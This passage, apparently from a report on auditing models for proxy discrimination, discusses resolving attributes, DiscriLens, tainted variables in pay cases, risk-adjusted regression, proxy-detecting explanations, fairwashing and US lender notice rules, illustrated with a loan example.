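The survey suggests that working hours could explain a difference in salaries between men and women, but that being recorded as a husband or wife could not. Even working hours can be contentious. The National Academies advise comparing hourly wages if employees choose their own hours, but annual salaries if the alleged discrimination affects how many hours they work. Otherwise, an employer that gave women fewer shifts could cite their shorter hours to explain their lower pay.

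### Searching for gaps with DiscriLens

With more than a few attributes, checking every subgroup by hand becomes impractical. Wang and colleagues built a visual tool called DiscriLens that searches for gaps while leaving out the attributes that an analyst has marked as proxies. It works in four steps:

1. A causal discovery algorithm looks for the direct causes of the outcome, which may be a decision in the training data or a model's prediction.
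2. DiscriLens removes the protected attribute and any proxies from this list. The remaining attributes are its suggested resolving attributes, and the analyst can drag attributes in or out.
3. A second algorithm looks for rules that link combinations of attribute values to the outcome. In census data, for example, a rule might link federal employment, little education and a working week of more than 65 hours to a low income.
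4. DiscriLens compares the protected and comparison groups within each combination. It keeps a combination if its definition includes every resolving attribute and no proxies, and if the gap exceeds a threshold.

The gap in a subgroup s is the risk difference

RD(s) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, s) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, s)

where Y = 1 is the favourable outcome, A = 1 is the protected group and A = 0 is the comparison group. DiscriLens keeps the subgroup if RD(s) is larger than the threshold τ (tau) in either direction, so it can also find discrimination against the comparison group.

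On the loan data, the first step should identify both the qualification and the postcode as direct causes. Unless the analyst marked the postcode as a proxy, DiscriLens would hold both equal and find no gap. This default is awkward for an audit because the direct causes of a model's decisions are the attributes it uses, so the tool is more likely to suggest a proxy as a justification when the model relies heavily on it.

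Once the analyst marked the postcode as a proxy, the search would find two subgroups, qualified and unqualified applicants, each with a 15-point gap. It would keep both at a threshold of 10 points and neither at 25.

Subgroups may also include context attributes, which can accidentally reintroduce a proxy. Suppose all northern applicants use one bank branch and all southern applicants use another. Equally qualified people at the same branch would have the same approval rate whatever their race, so an auditor who looked only at results by branch would miss the effect of postcodes. The auditor should also check the wider subgroups that combine both branches.

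#### The student records

Wang and colleagues demonstrated DiscriLens on student records with the help of a professor who had taught for more than ten years. The outcome was whether a student scored more than 69 on a test, female students were the protected group, and the threshold was 25 points. The professor accepted all four resolving attributes that DiscriLens suggested: how often students viewed announcements, how often they raised their hands, how many days they were absent, and a parental relationship attribute with values such as "father" and "mom".

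Male and female students got high scores at different rates in the training data, but DiscriLens found no subgroup with a gap above the threshold. The professor suspected that the resolving attributes accounted for the difference. When he removed absence and parental relationship from the resolving attributes, DiscriLens found subgroups with large gaps.

Wang and colleagues treat this as confirmation of the professor's theory. It shows that the result depended on those two attributes, but not that they justify a difference in scores. Absence clearly affects how much a student learns. It is much harder to see why a parental relationship should excuse a gap between male and female students, and another analyst might reasonably have left it out from the start. Because the professor moved both attributes, the case does not show how much the result depended on either one.

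The professor then examined models' predictions for students not in the training data. This time DiscriLens found gaps even with all four attributes in the resolving set, and most disadvantaged male students. In the most accurate model, every such gap was among students absent for more than seven days. The model predicted high scores for almost everyone with fewer absences, which left little room for a gap.

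#### What the user study measured

Wang and colleagues also tested DiscriLens on 16 engineering postgraduates who had experience with machine learning. The participants answered questions about two datasets, such as which subgroup had a gap that varied within it, both with DiscriLens and with a diagram of overlapping sets and a searchable table. They were faster with DiscriLens, and more accurate on all but one task with the smaller dataset, where the difference was not statistically significant.

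The questions were about what was on the screen, so they had correct answers. One task asked participants to compare the gaps under several lists of resolving attributes, but not to decide which list was right. The study is good evidence that people with this training can read the display, but it did not test whether they would choose proxies well.

#### Chance findings in small subgroups

Dividing people by several attributes at once can create very small subgroups, in which large gaps often arise by chance. Suppose a subgroup contains ten women and ten men, and each person has a 50% chance of a high score. The shares of women and men with high scores will differ by more than 25 percentage points about 26% of the time. With 100 women and 100 men, a gap that large would occur about three times in 10,000.

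Wang and colleagues give an example rule for the Adult census data with a support of 16, meaning that only 16 of the dataset's 45,222 people match both the rule's conditions and its predicted outcome. DiscriLens displays the size of each subgroup, so a careful user can ignore the smallest ones, but its threshold does not account for sampling error.

Chance may also partly explain the gaps among the new students. Wang and colleagues found no similar increase when they repeated the analysis on the much larger Adult dataset, and they suggest that models trained on large datasets may be more stable. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes a stricter approach by Cherian and Candès, who treat an audit as many statistical tests and calculate limits on the gap that hold for all groups at once.

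### "Tainted" variables in pay cases

Courts were arguing over which variables to condition on long before anyone audited a machine-learning model. In cases about unequal pay, employers often attribute the gap to differences in rank or experience between men and women, and the other side replies that those differences result from discrimination.

CAUT, the Canadian Association of University Teachers, calls a variable "tainted" if gender discrimination may have influenced it. Academic rank is the usual example. If a university promotes men faster than equally good women, comparing only people of the same rank will hide part of the pay gap. CAUT also reports Dean and Clifton's counter-argument that leaving rank out can lead analysts to misattribute differences in pay.

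The Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, faced this dispute in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988). Women doctors on the faculty of the university's medical school alleged that it paid them less because of their sex. Both sides agreed that experience, publications and department affected pay. The university also wanted to hold rank equal. The women argued that this would be fair only with clear evidence that discrimination had played no part in promotions.

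The Second Circuit allowed rank as a variable. The trial judge had found that the university promoted people on merit, and the women had dropped their claim about promotions before the trial. For any other variable, the university had to show that it either actually affected salaries or adequately measured productivity, and that it was not "tainted by sex discrimination". The university also had to show that leaving the variable out had exaggerated the gap, and could not just list variables that the women's experts had omitted.

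The evidence depended heavily on the choice of variables. With the women's variables and the data both sides had agreed on, the difference in pay among people hired before 1972 was statistically significant in at least five of the six years from 1974 to 1979. Adding some of the university's variables left it significant in only two. The court sent the case back for a new trial.

Other courts have made similar judgments about particular variables, according to the National Academies. In *James v. Stockham Valves* (1977), an appeals court rejected as circular an employer's claim that skill level explained racial differences in pay and assignments. In *Moussouris v. Microsoft* (2018), a judge agreed that an expert could leave out two variables that gender bias might have affected. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York* (1988), a court accepted rank as a variable after the university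 showed that it had not discriminated when assigning initial ranks or granting promotions.

A tainted variable is not quite the same as a proxy. In the disputes over rank, the courts asked whether the employer's own decisions had been biased. By that standard, the loan postcode and the qualification would be tainted only if the bank had influenced where people lived or studied. A risk grade that the bank's own staff had given each customer would be a closer parallel to rank. The grade might reveal little about race and be highly relevant to a loan. But if staff had marked down members of the protected group, holding the grade equal would hide the effect of the staff's bias.

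### Comparing people with the same risk

Jung and colleagues propose a method that avoids judging attributes one by one. They call it risk-adjusted regression, and for loans it would have three steps:

1. Use everything known about each applicant, including race and any proxies, to estimate how likely they are to repay.
2. Compare the groups' approval rates among people who are equally likely to repay, without holding anything else equal.
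3. Calculate how strongly an unrecorded attribute would have to affect the results to overturn the conclusion.

An attribute can then justify a difference only as far as it helps to predict repayment. If northern and southern applicants with the same qualification repay equally often, comparing people with the same risk means comparing people with the same qualification, and the gap is 15 points. If everyone is equally likely to repay, the gap is 30 points. Under the repayment rates assumed earlier, which rise by the same amount for either attribute, the gap is zero because everyone with the same risk has the same chance of approval. The repayment records therefore determine which figure in the grid applies.

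Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011, replacing the likelihood of repayment with the likelihood of carrying a weapon. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk. The gaps were substantially larger than in an ordinary regression that held all the recorded attributes equal, which suggests that the regression hid part of the difference.

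The method suits decisions with a clear, measurable aim, but the data may be incomplete. A bank, for example, has no repayment records for the people it refused. The method also counts predictive value alone as a justification, which Hellman rejects for proxies. Because the risk estimate includes race, race could itself justify part of the gap. Jung and colleagues include protected attributes because leaving them out can distort the estimates. For instance, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so an estimate that ignored sex would overstate women's risk.

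The third step is useful even to an auditor who rejects the other two. Suppose loan officers had made the decisions, and the bank claimed that some unrecorded attribute explained the 15-point gap that remains after holding the qualification equal. If that attribute raised an applicant's chance of approval by 30 points, it would have to be 50 percentage points more common in the comparison group among equally qualified people, or 75 points more common if it raised the chance by only 20 points. To support its claim, the bank would need to name an attribute distributed that unevenly.

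### Measuring the gap before considering any justification

An auditor can also measure the gap first and ask later whether it is justified. When Relman Colfax first measured the gap in approvals for Upstart's model, it did not control for any credit criteria, because doing so could "mask" the model's disparate impact. A lender may have a good reason to use a certain risk score, but another score might predict repayment equally well and produce a smaller gap. If the auditor had controlled for the lender's score from the start and the gap had disappeared, nobody would have a reason to look for that alternative.

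The monitor left the lender's reasons to the later steps of its disparate-impact analysis, so it stressed that an unadjusted gap did not prove a violation. It also accepted that holding credit criteria equal can help in a different kind of case, about whether people using their own judgment have discriminated.

An audit that conditions on no attributes can still hold some equal through its choice of applicants. The monitor counted only people who met the minimum requirements of at least one of Upstart's partner banks, which could include a minimum credit score, because the model did not assess anyone else. The monitor compared this pool with all applicants in the first quarter of 2021 and found that each protected group made up a very similar share of both, so the restriction probably had little effect on the gap.

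In the loan data, the same kind of restriction would have a much larger effect. If the bank turned away unqualified people before they could apply, the data would contain only the 1,600 qualified applicants. The gap would be 15 points instead of 30, even if the auditor held nothing equal.

### Reporting every defensible classification

The professor who worked with DiscriLens noticed that its results depended heavily on the person using it. "Two analysts might draw opposite conclusions," he said. Wang and colleagues agree that an analyst's choices can introduce bias, and suggest comparing results from different settings before drawing a conclusion.

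Analysts in other fields have had the same problem. In one experiment, 73 teams of social scientists tested the same hypothesis on the same data and reached conflicting conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) repeated the exercise with AI analysts. On one question, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, partly because they controlled for different numbers of attributes.

*Flowco* (2025) reproduces a mortgage study that measured how being a woman affected approval under every combination of control variables. The estimate depended most on whether the analysis controlled for marital status and race. US law protects both attributes, so a lender could not cite either as a reason for refusing women. An analyst might still control for race to separate the effect of sex from that of race.

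A multiverse analysis, a popular way to check a result, runs every combination of controls, but it mixes sensible combinations with ones that nobody would defend. Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, suggests first writing down the rival theories about the disputed variables, then working out which controls each theory allows and reporting the results for each theory separately.

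Okubo's study of union wages shows why this helps. An analyst should control for occupation if it influences who joins a union, but not if joining a union influences a person's occupation. When Okubo pooled the estimates from every combination of controls, one in five suggested that unions lowered wages. Yet under each of the six theories that could be tested with the data, unions raised wages by a statistically significant amount. In a second study, of job training, estimates ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. They varied this much because some analyses ignored what people had earned before the training, and Okubo could cite no theory that supported leaving it out.

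An auditor can do the same with rival classifications instead of rival theories, although classing the qualification as resolving is partly a moral judgment, while a theory about unions is either true or false. People will also disagree about which alternatives are defensible. Okubo describes a similar argument among social scientists. Auspurg set out rules that only 1,152 of another team's 92,160 analyses passed, and the team replied that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested".

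A workable rule for an audit is to vary only the attributes on which the reviewers disagreed. Each one doubles the number of results, so three attributes produce eight results and ten produce 1,024. The auditor should publish all the results. *Same Model, Different People* cites research in which such choices gave one model very different fairness scores, so a company could "hack" the audit by publishing only the most flattering result.

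The auditor also needs to vary the disputed attributes both separately and together. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own software for approving medical treatment in advance, held one attribute equal at a time as a check on its main analysis. Differences in error rates by sex, age and socioeconomic status stayed within five percentage points throughout. The results for race were less certain because some groups were small.

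On the loan data, a check that held one attribute equal at a time would find a gap of 15 points with the qualification held equal and 15 with the postcode held equal. The result would look stable, even though the gap is 30 points when neither is held equal and zero when both are.

If the reviewers agreed that the qualification was resolving but disagreed about the postcode, the auditor would report both a gap of 15 points if the postcode is a proxy and no gap if it justifies a difference. The auditor should include the reviewers' reasons for each classification beside these figures, so that a regulator or a court can see which judgment the bank's defence depends on.

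## Explaining a single decision when a proxy is involved

An applicant who has been turned down for a loan wants to know why, and she cannot learn that from approval rates for whole groups. The bank has to explain its decision about her, which may mean mentioning a proxy.

The loan model is partly random, since it approves only half of the applicants who have one of the two attributes. A single decision is easier to explain under a fixed rule, so suppose the bank approves everyone who has both the qualification and a northern postcode, and refuses everyone else. One applicant from the protected group has the qualification but lives in the south, so the bank refuses her.

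### Explanations that guarantee the decision

An abductive explanation is a set of a person's attribute values that guarantees the decision, so anyone who shares those values gets the same result, whatever their other attributes. Every value in the set is needed for that guarantee, although another explanation of the same decision may contain fewer values. For this applicant, the only abductive explanation is that she lives in the south.

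A simple procedure finds one such explanation:

1. Start with all of the person's attribute values.
2. Remove one value, and check whether any possible applicant who shares the remaining values would get a different decision.
3. If so, put the value back. Otherwise, leave it out.
4. Repeat this for every other attribute.

The order in which the procedure removes attributes can affect the explanation. Suppose a second applicant lives in the south and has no qualification. If the procedure removes the postcode first, the missing qualification still guarantees a refusal, so the explanation is "no qualification". If it removes the qualification first, the explanation is "lives in the south". Both explanations are correct, but only the second mentions the proxy.

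### Inferring the protected attribute

In *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, Sonna and Grastien (2025) use abductive explanations to look for proxies. They trained a small neural network on a version of German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, simplified to ten yes-or-no attributes, including gender. Their main example is an applicant they call Yahya, a single man who wants a car loan. The network classed him as a good credit risk.

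The explanation for this decision was Yahya's age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the purpose of the new one and his marital status. These values guaranteed the same result for a man or a woman, so by the usual test the decision did not depend on gender.

Sonna and Grastien then added background knowledge, meaning constraints that every real applicant satisfies. They took one constraint from the dataset, which contained no single women who wanted a car loan. Under this constraint, any single applicant who wants a car loan must be a man. Yahya's explanation includes both values, so the only real applicants it covers are men, even though it does not mention gender.

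Their definition of a proxy generalises this reasoning. Let K be the background knowledge, p the protected attribute and q another attribute. Then q is a proxy for p if there is some context Φ (phi), a condition that mentions neither p nor q, for which:

- K and Φ alone do not determine the value of p
- K, Φ and a particular value of q do determine it
- at least one person could satisfy K and Φ and have that value of q

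In Yahya's case, the context is being single, q is the purpose of the loan and p is gender. Among single applicants, wanting a car reveals that the applicant is a man.

Sonna and Grastien also prove that the method can't find a proxy if the background knowledge never mentions the protected attribute, because no conclusion about an attribute can follow from premises that don't mention it. An auditor who gives the method no facts about race will therefore find no proxy for race in any model, including one that redlines.

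The facts also have to hold without exception. In the loan data, both groups include people with every combination of the two attributes, so by this definition neither attribute is a proxy for race.

A constraint taken from data may also hold only for the people in that data. Sonna and Grastien's constraint rules out single women who want car loans, although single women do borrow money to buy cars. It therefore excludes Hawa, one of their own invented applicants.

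Under their definition, a decision about a person is biased only if every explanation of it depends on the protected attribute, either directly or through background knowledge. They report only one explanation for Yahya, so the example shows how the method works but does not fully establish that the decision was biased.

### Using "aptitude" to judge the treatment

To judge whether a biased decision is also unfair, Sonna and Grastien use aptitude, a quality that matters for the decision and does not depend on group membership. Equally reliable borrowers from two groups may have different recorded attributes, so the analyst supplies a mapping that pairs the attribute values of one group with equivalent values in the other. The decision is fair if someone of the same aptitude in the other group would get the same decision.

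To find a woman equivalent to Yahya, they kept his age, savings and loan length, which they assumed did not depend on gender. Their mapping paired a single man who wants a car with a woman who is not single. The network also classed her as a good risk, so they concluded that Yahya was treated fairly, even though the explanation applied only to men.

This conclusion depends on the mapping, and the paper gives no evidence that the two people are equally likely to repay. In the loan example, a reviewer might decide that living in the south is unrelated to reliability, and pair a qualified southerner from the protected group with a qualified northerner from the comparison group. The bank refuses the southerner and approves the northerner, so its treatment of the southerner is unfair. Another reviewer might believe that southerners in both groups are riskier and pair southerners with southerners,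 in which case the treatment would be fair.

The method has had little testing. Ten yes-or-no attributes allow only 1,024 possible applicants, while a commercial model may have hundreds of inputs, many of them numerical. Sonna and Grastien suggest a way to extend the method to other kinds of attribute but leave experiments on larger datasets to future work.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

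A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a person's attributes that would reverse the decision. The qualified southern applicant would have got her loan if she had lived in the north. The applicant with neither a northern postcode nor the qualification would have needed both. So a counterfactual for this second applicant has to mention the postcode, but an abductive explanation can leave it out.

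In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), counterfactuals serve to detect proxies in models trained without protected attributes. The method works as follows:

1. Train the model that makes the decisions, without the protected attribute.
2. Train a separate classifier to predict the protected attribute from the remaining ones.
3. For each person with an unfavourable result, generate 100 altered versions that would get a favourable one.
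4. Count how often the classifier assigns an altered version to the other group. Each such change is a "flip".

Cornacchia and colleagues tested ten types of model, three of them designed to reduce bias. The table gives the range of average flip rates for the other seven when the software could create artificial people.

| Data | Disadvantaged group | Flips | Other group | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
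| Adult | Women | 77–81% | Men | 7–10% |
| Adult, after removing attributes correlated with protected ones | Women | 37–95% | Men | 3–19% |
| Crime | Other races | 78–85% | White | 4–8% |
| German Credit | Women | 0–71% | Men | 29–39% |

The researchers altered a woman's record in the Adult census data until a model predicted the favourable outcome, an income above $50,000. The classifier usually labelled the altered record as a man's.

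Removing the most closely correlated attributes did not solve the problem. The classifier could still predict sex from the six remaining attributes with an AUC of 0.79, down from 0.94. For one neural network, the flip rate among women rose from 80% to 95%. The models designed to reduce bias gave mixed results. One lowered the rate for women in the original Adult data to 25% but raised the rate for men to 64%.

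The German results are much less reliable because the test set contained only 100 people and the classifier's AUC for sex was 0.71. Two of the ten models had no flips among women, which Cornacchia and colleagues attribute to the small sample and the weak classifier.

To identify individual proxies, the researchers correlated the change in each attribute with the change in the classifier's estimated probability that the person was a man. In the reduced Adult data, the strongest correlations were for weekly working hours (0.57), years of education (0.54) and clerical work (−0.52). The estimate tended to rise with longer hours and more education, and to fall with a move to clerical work.

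These figures show which changes make a record look male, but not whether the attributes are illegitimate grounds for a prediction. In the Adult data, the share of men who earn more than $50,000 is 20 percentage points higher than the share of women. High earners' records therefore tend to look like men's, so even a model that predicted everyone's income correctly might produce many flips.

An auditor could check such a ranking with the method of repeated removal and retraining that Cornacchia later used with Ceccon and others.

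### Explanations chosen to make a model look fair

The bank would mislead the applicant with neither attribute if it told her only that she lacks the qualification, even though this is true. She may spend two years earning the qualification, apply again and be refused because of her postcode. The first letter would have given her, or a regulator reading it, no reason to suspect redlining.

Researchers call the deliberate version of this "fairwashing", a term Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues introduced in 2019. They generated many simple sets of rules that imitated an unfair model, then selected ones that matched most of its decisions but looked fairer than the model. A company could publish such rules as an explanation of its model, and an outsider who checked them against a sample of decisions would find that most matched.

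A developer can also design a model to mislead the tools that explain it. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this in 2020 with LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that alter a person's record and measure how the model's output changes. Many of the altered records do not resemble those of real people. The researchers built a model that discriminated when a record looked realistic but used a harmless attribute when it did not, and the tools often reported the harmless attribute as the most important.

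Sonna and Grastien also prove that, if the background knowledge allows a proxy, two models can make identical decisions about every real person while only one fails the usual test of changing the protected attribute alone. The models differ only in how they treat people who cannot exist. For example, if no single women wanted car loans, a lender could program its model to approve such women. Changing Yahya's gender would then never change his result, even though no woman would benefit.

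An auditor can guard against these tricks by testing the working model on realistic records that the lender did not choose, as in the intervention tests described earlier. Asking for every minimal explanation of a decision, instead of accepting the first one offered, also helps.

### What US lenders must tell refused applicants

US law requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, even if those reasons are embarrassing. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It must either give its reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them.

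The reasons must be specific. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that a lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

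A lender can identify the principal reasons in several ways, one of which is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants. The bank's fixed rule is equivalent to giving 30 points for each attribute and requiring 60 for approval. Half of all applicants have each attribute, so the average is 15 points for each. The qualified southern applicant is 15 points above average for her qualification and 15 below for her postcode, so the bank must name the postcode. The applicant with neither attribute is 15 points below average on both, so the bank should give both reasons. "No qualification" would be a valid abductive explanation of her refusal, but a notice that gave only that reason would be incomplete.

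The bank cannot replace "postcode" with a vaguer phrase either. The sample notices in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* list "length of residence" and "temporary residence" but not the location of a home. Under the instructions, ticking the closest reason on the list is not enough if the lender used a different one. The bank should write "postcode" on the line marked "Other".

These duties have survived recent changes in federal policy. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about refusal notices, one on complex algorithms and the other on the sample forms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In the second, the agency had warned lenders that used AI not to rely on the sample reasons if these were inaccurate, but the instructions to the forms still contain much the same warning. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists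 three principal changes made by the April 2026 rule that abolished the effects test, and none of them concerns these notices.

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The bank could write only "postcode", without adding that southern addresses score lower or that postcodes are linked to race. An applicant could easily assume that "postcode" was as good a reason as "insufficient income".

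The applicant's further rights depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies. If such a record came from a consumer reporting agency, the lender must name the agency, and the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If it came from another outside source, such as a landlord, the applicant can ask the lender in writing what kind of information it used.

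Colorado will require more from January 2027. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company that refuses someone with the help of an automated system must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review, where this is commercially reasonable. A federal credit notice is enough only if it also meets the state's requirements. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has adopted rules on when a company can decline to provide a human review. For the southern applicant, the human review matters more than the right to correct data, because the bank has recorded her postcode correctly.

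### Wording for the loan applicant

A letter to the qualified southern applicant should name the postcode without presenting it as a good reason. The bank could write:

> We refused your application because of your postcode. Our scoring system gives no points to addresses in the south of the city. An independent review found that postcode acts as a proxy for race in our lending decisions, and we do not believe it justifies refusing you a loan. You can ask for a member of staff to reconsider your application without your postcode by contacting [name, address and telephone number].

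The bank would also have to include the standard notice that federal law prohibits credit discrimination, with the name of the agency that enforces it.

Only the first sentence of the suggested wording gives information that the federal rules on reasons require. The bank's lawyers may object to the third sentence, because an applicant could use it as evidence against the bank. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus their compliance work on disparate treatment and proxy discrimination, which gives a bank another reason to be careful about what it admits. But a bank that believes the third sentence is true should stop using postcodes. The letter is most useful for applicants the bank refused before the audit or refuses while it is replacing the model.

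If the reviewers disagreed about the postcode, the letter should say so. The applicant with neither attribute needs a different letter, which gives both reasons and tells her that the bank would have refused her for the missing qualification alone. She would then know that reviewing her application without the postcode would not get her the loan, and that under the current rule, earning the qualification would not be enough either.
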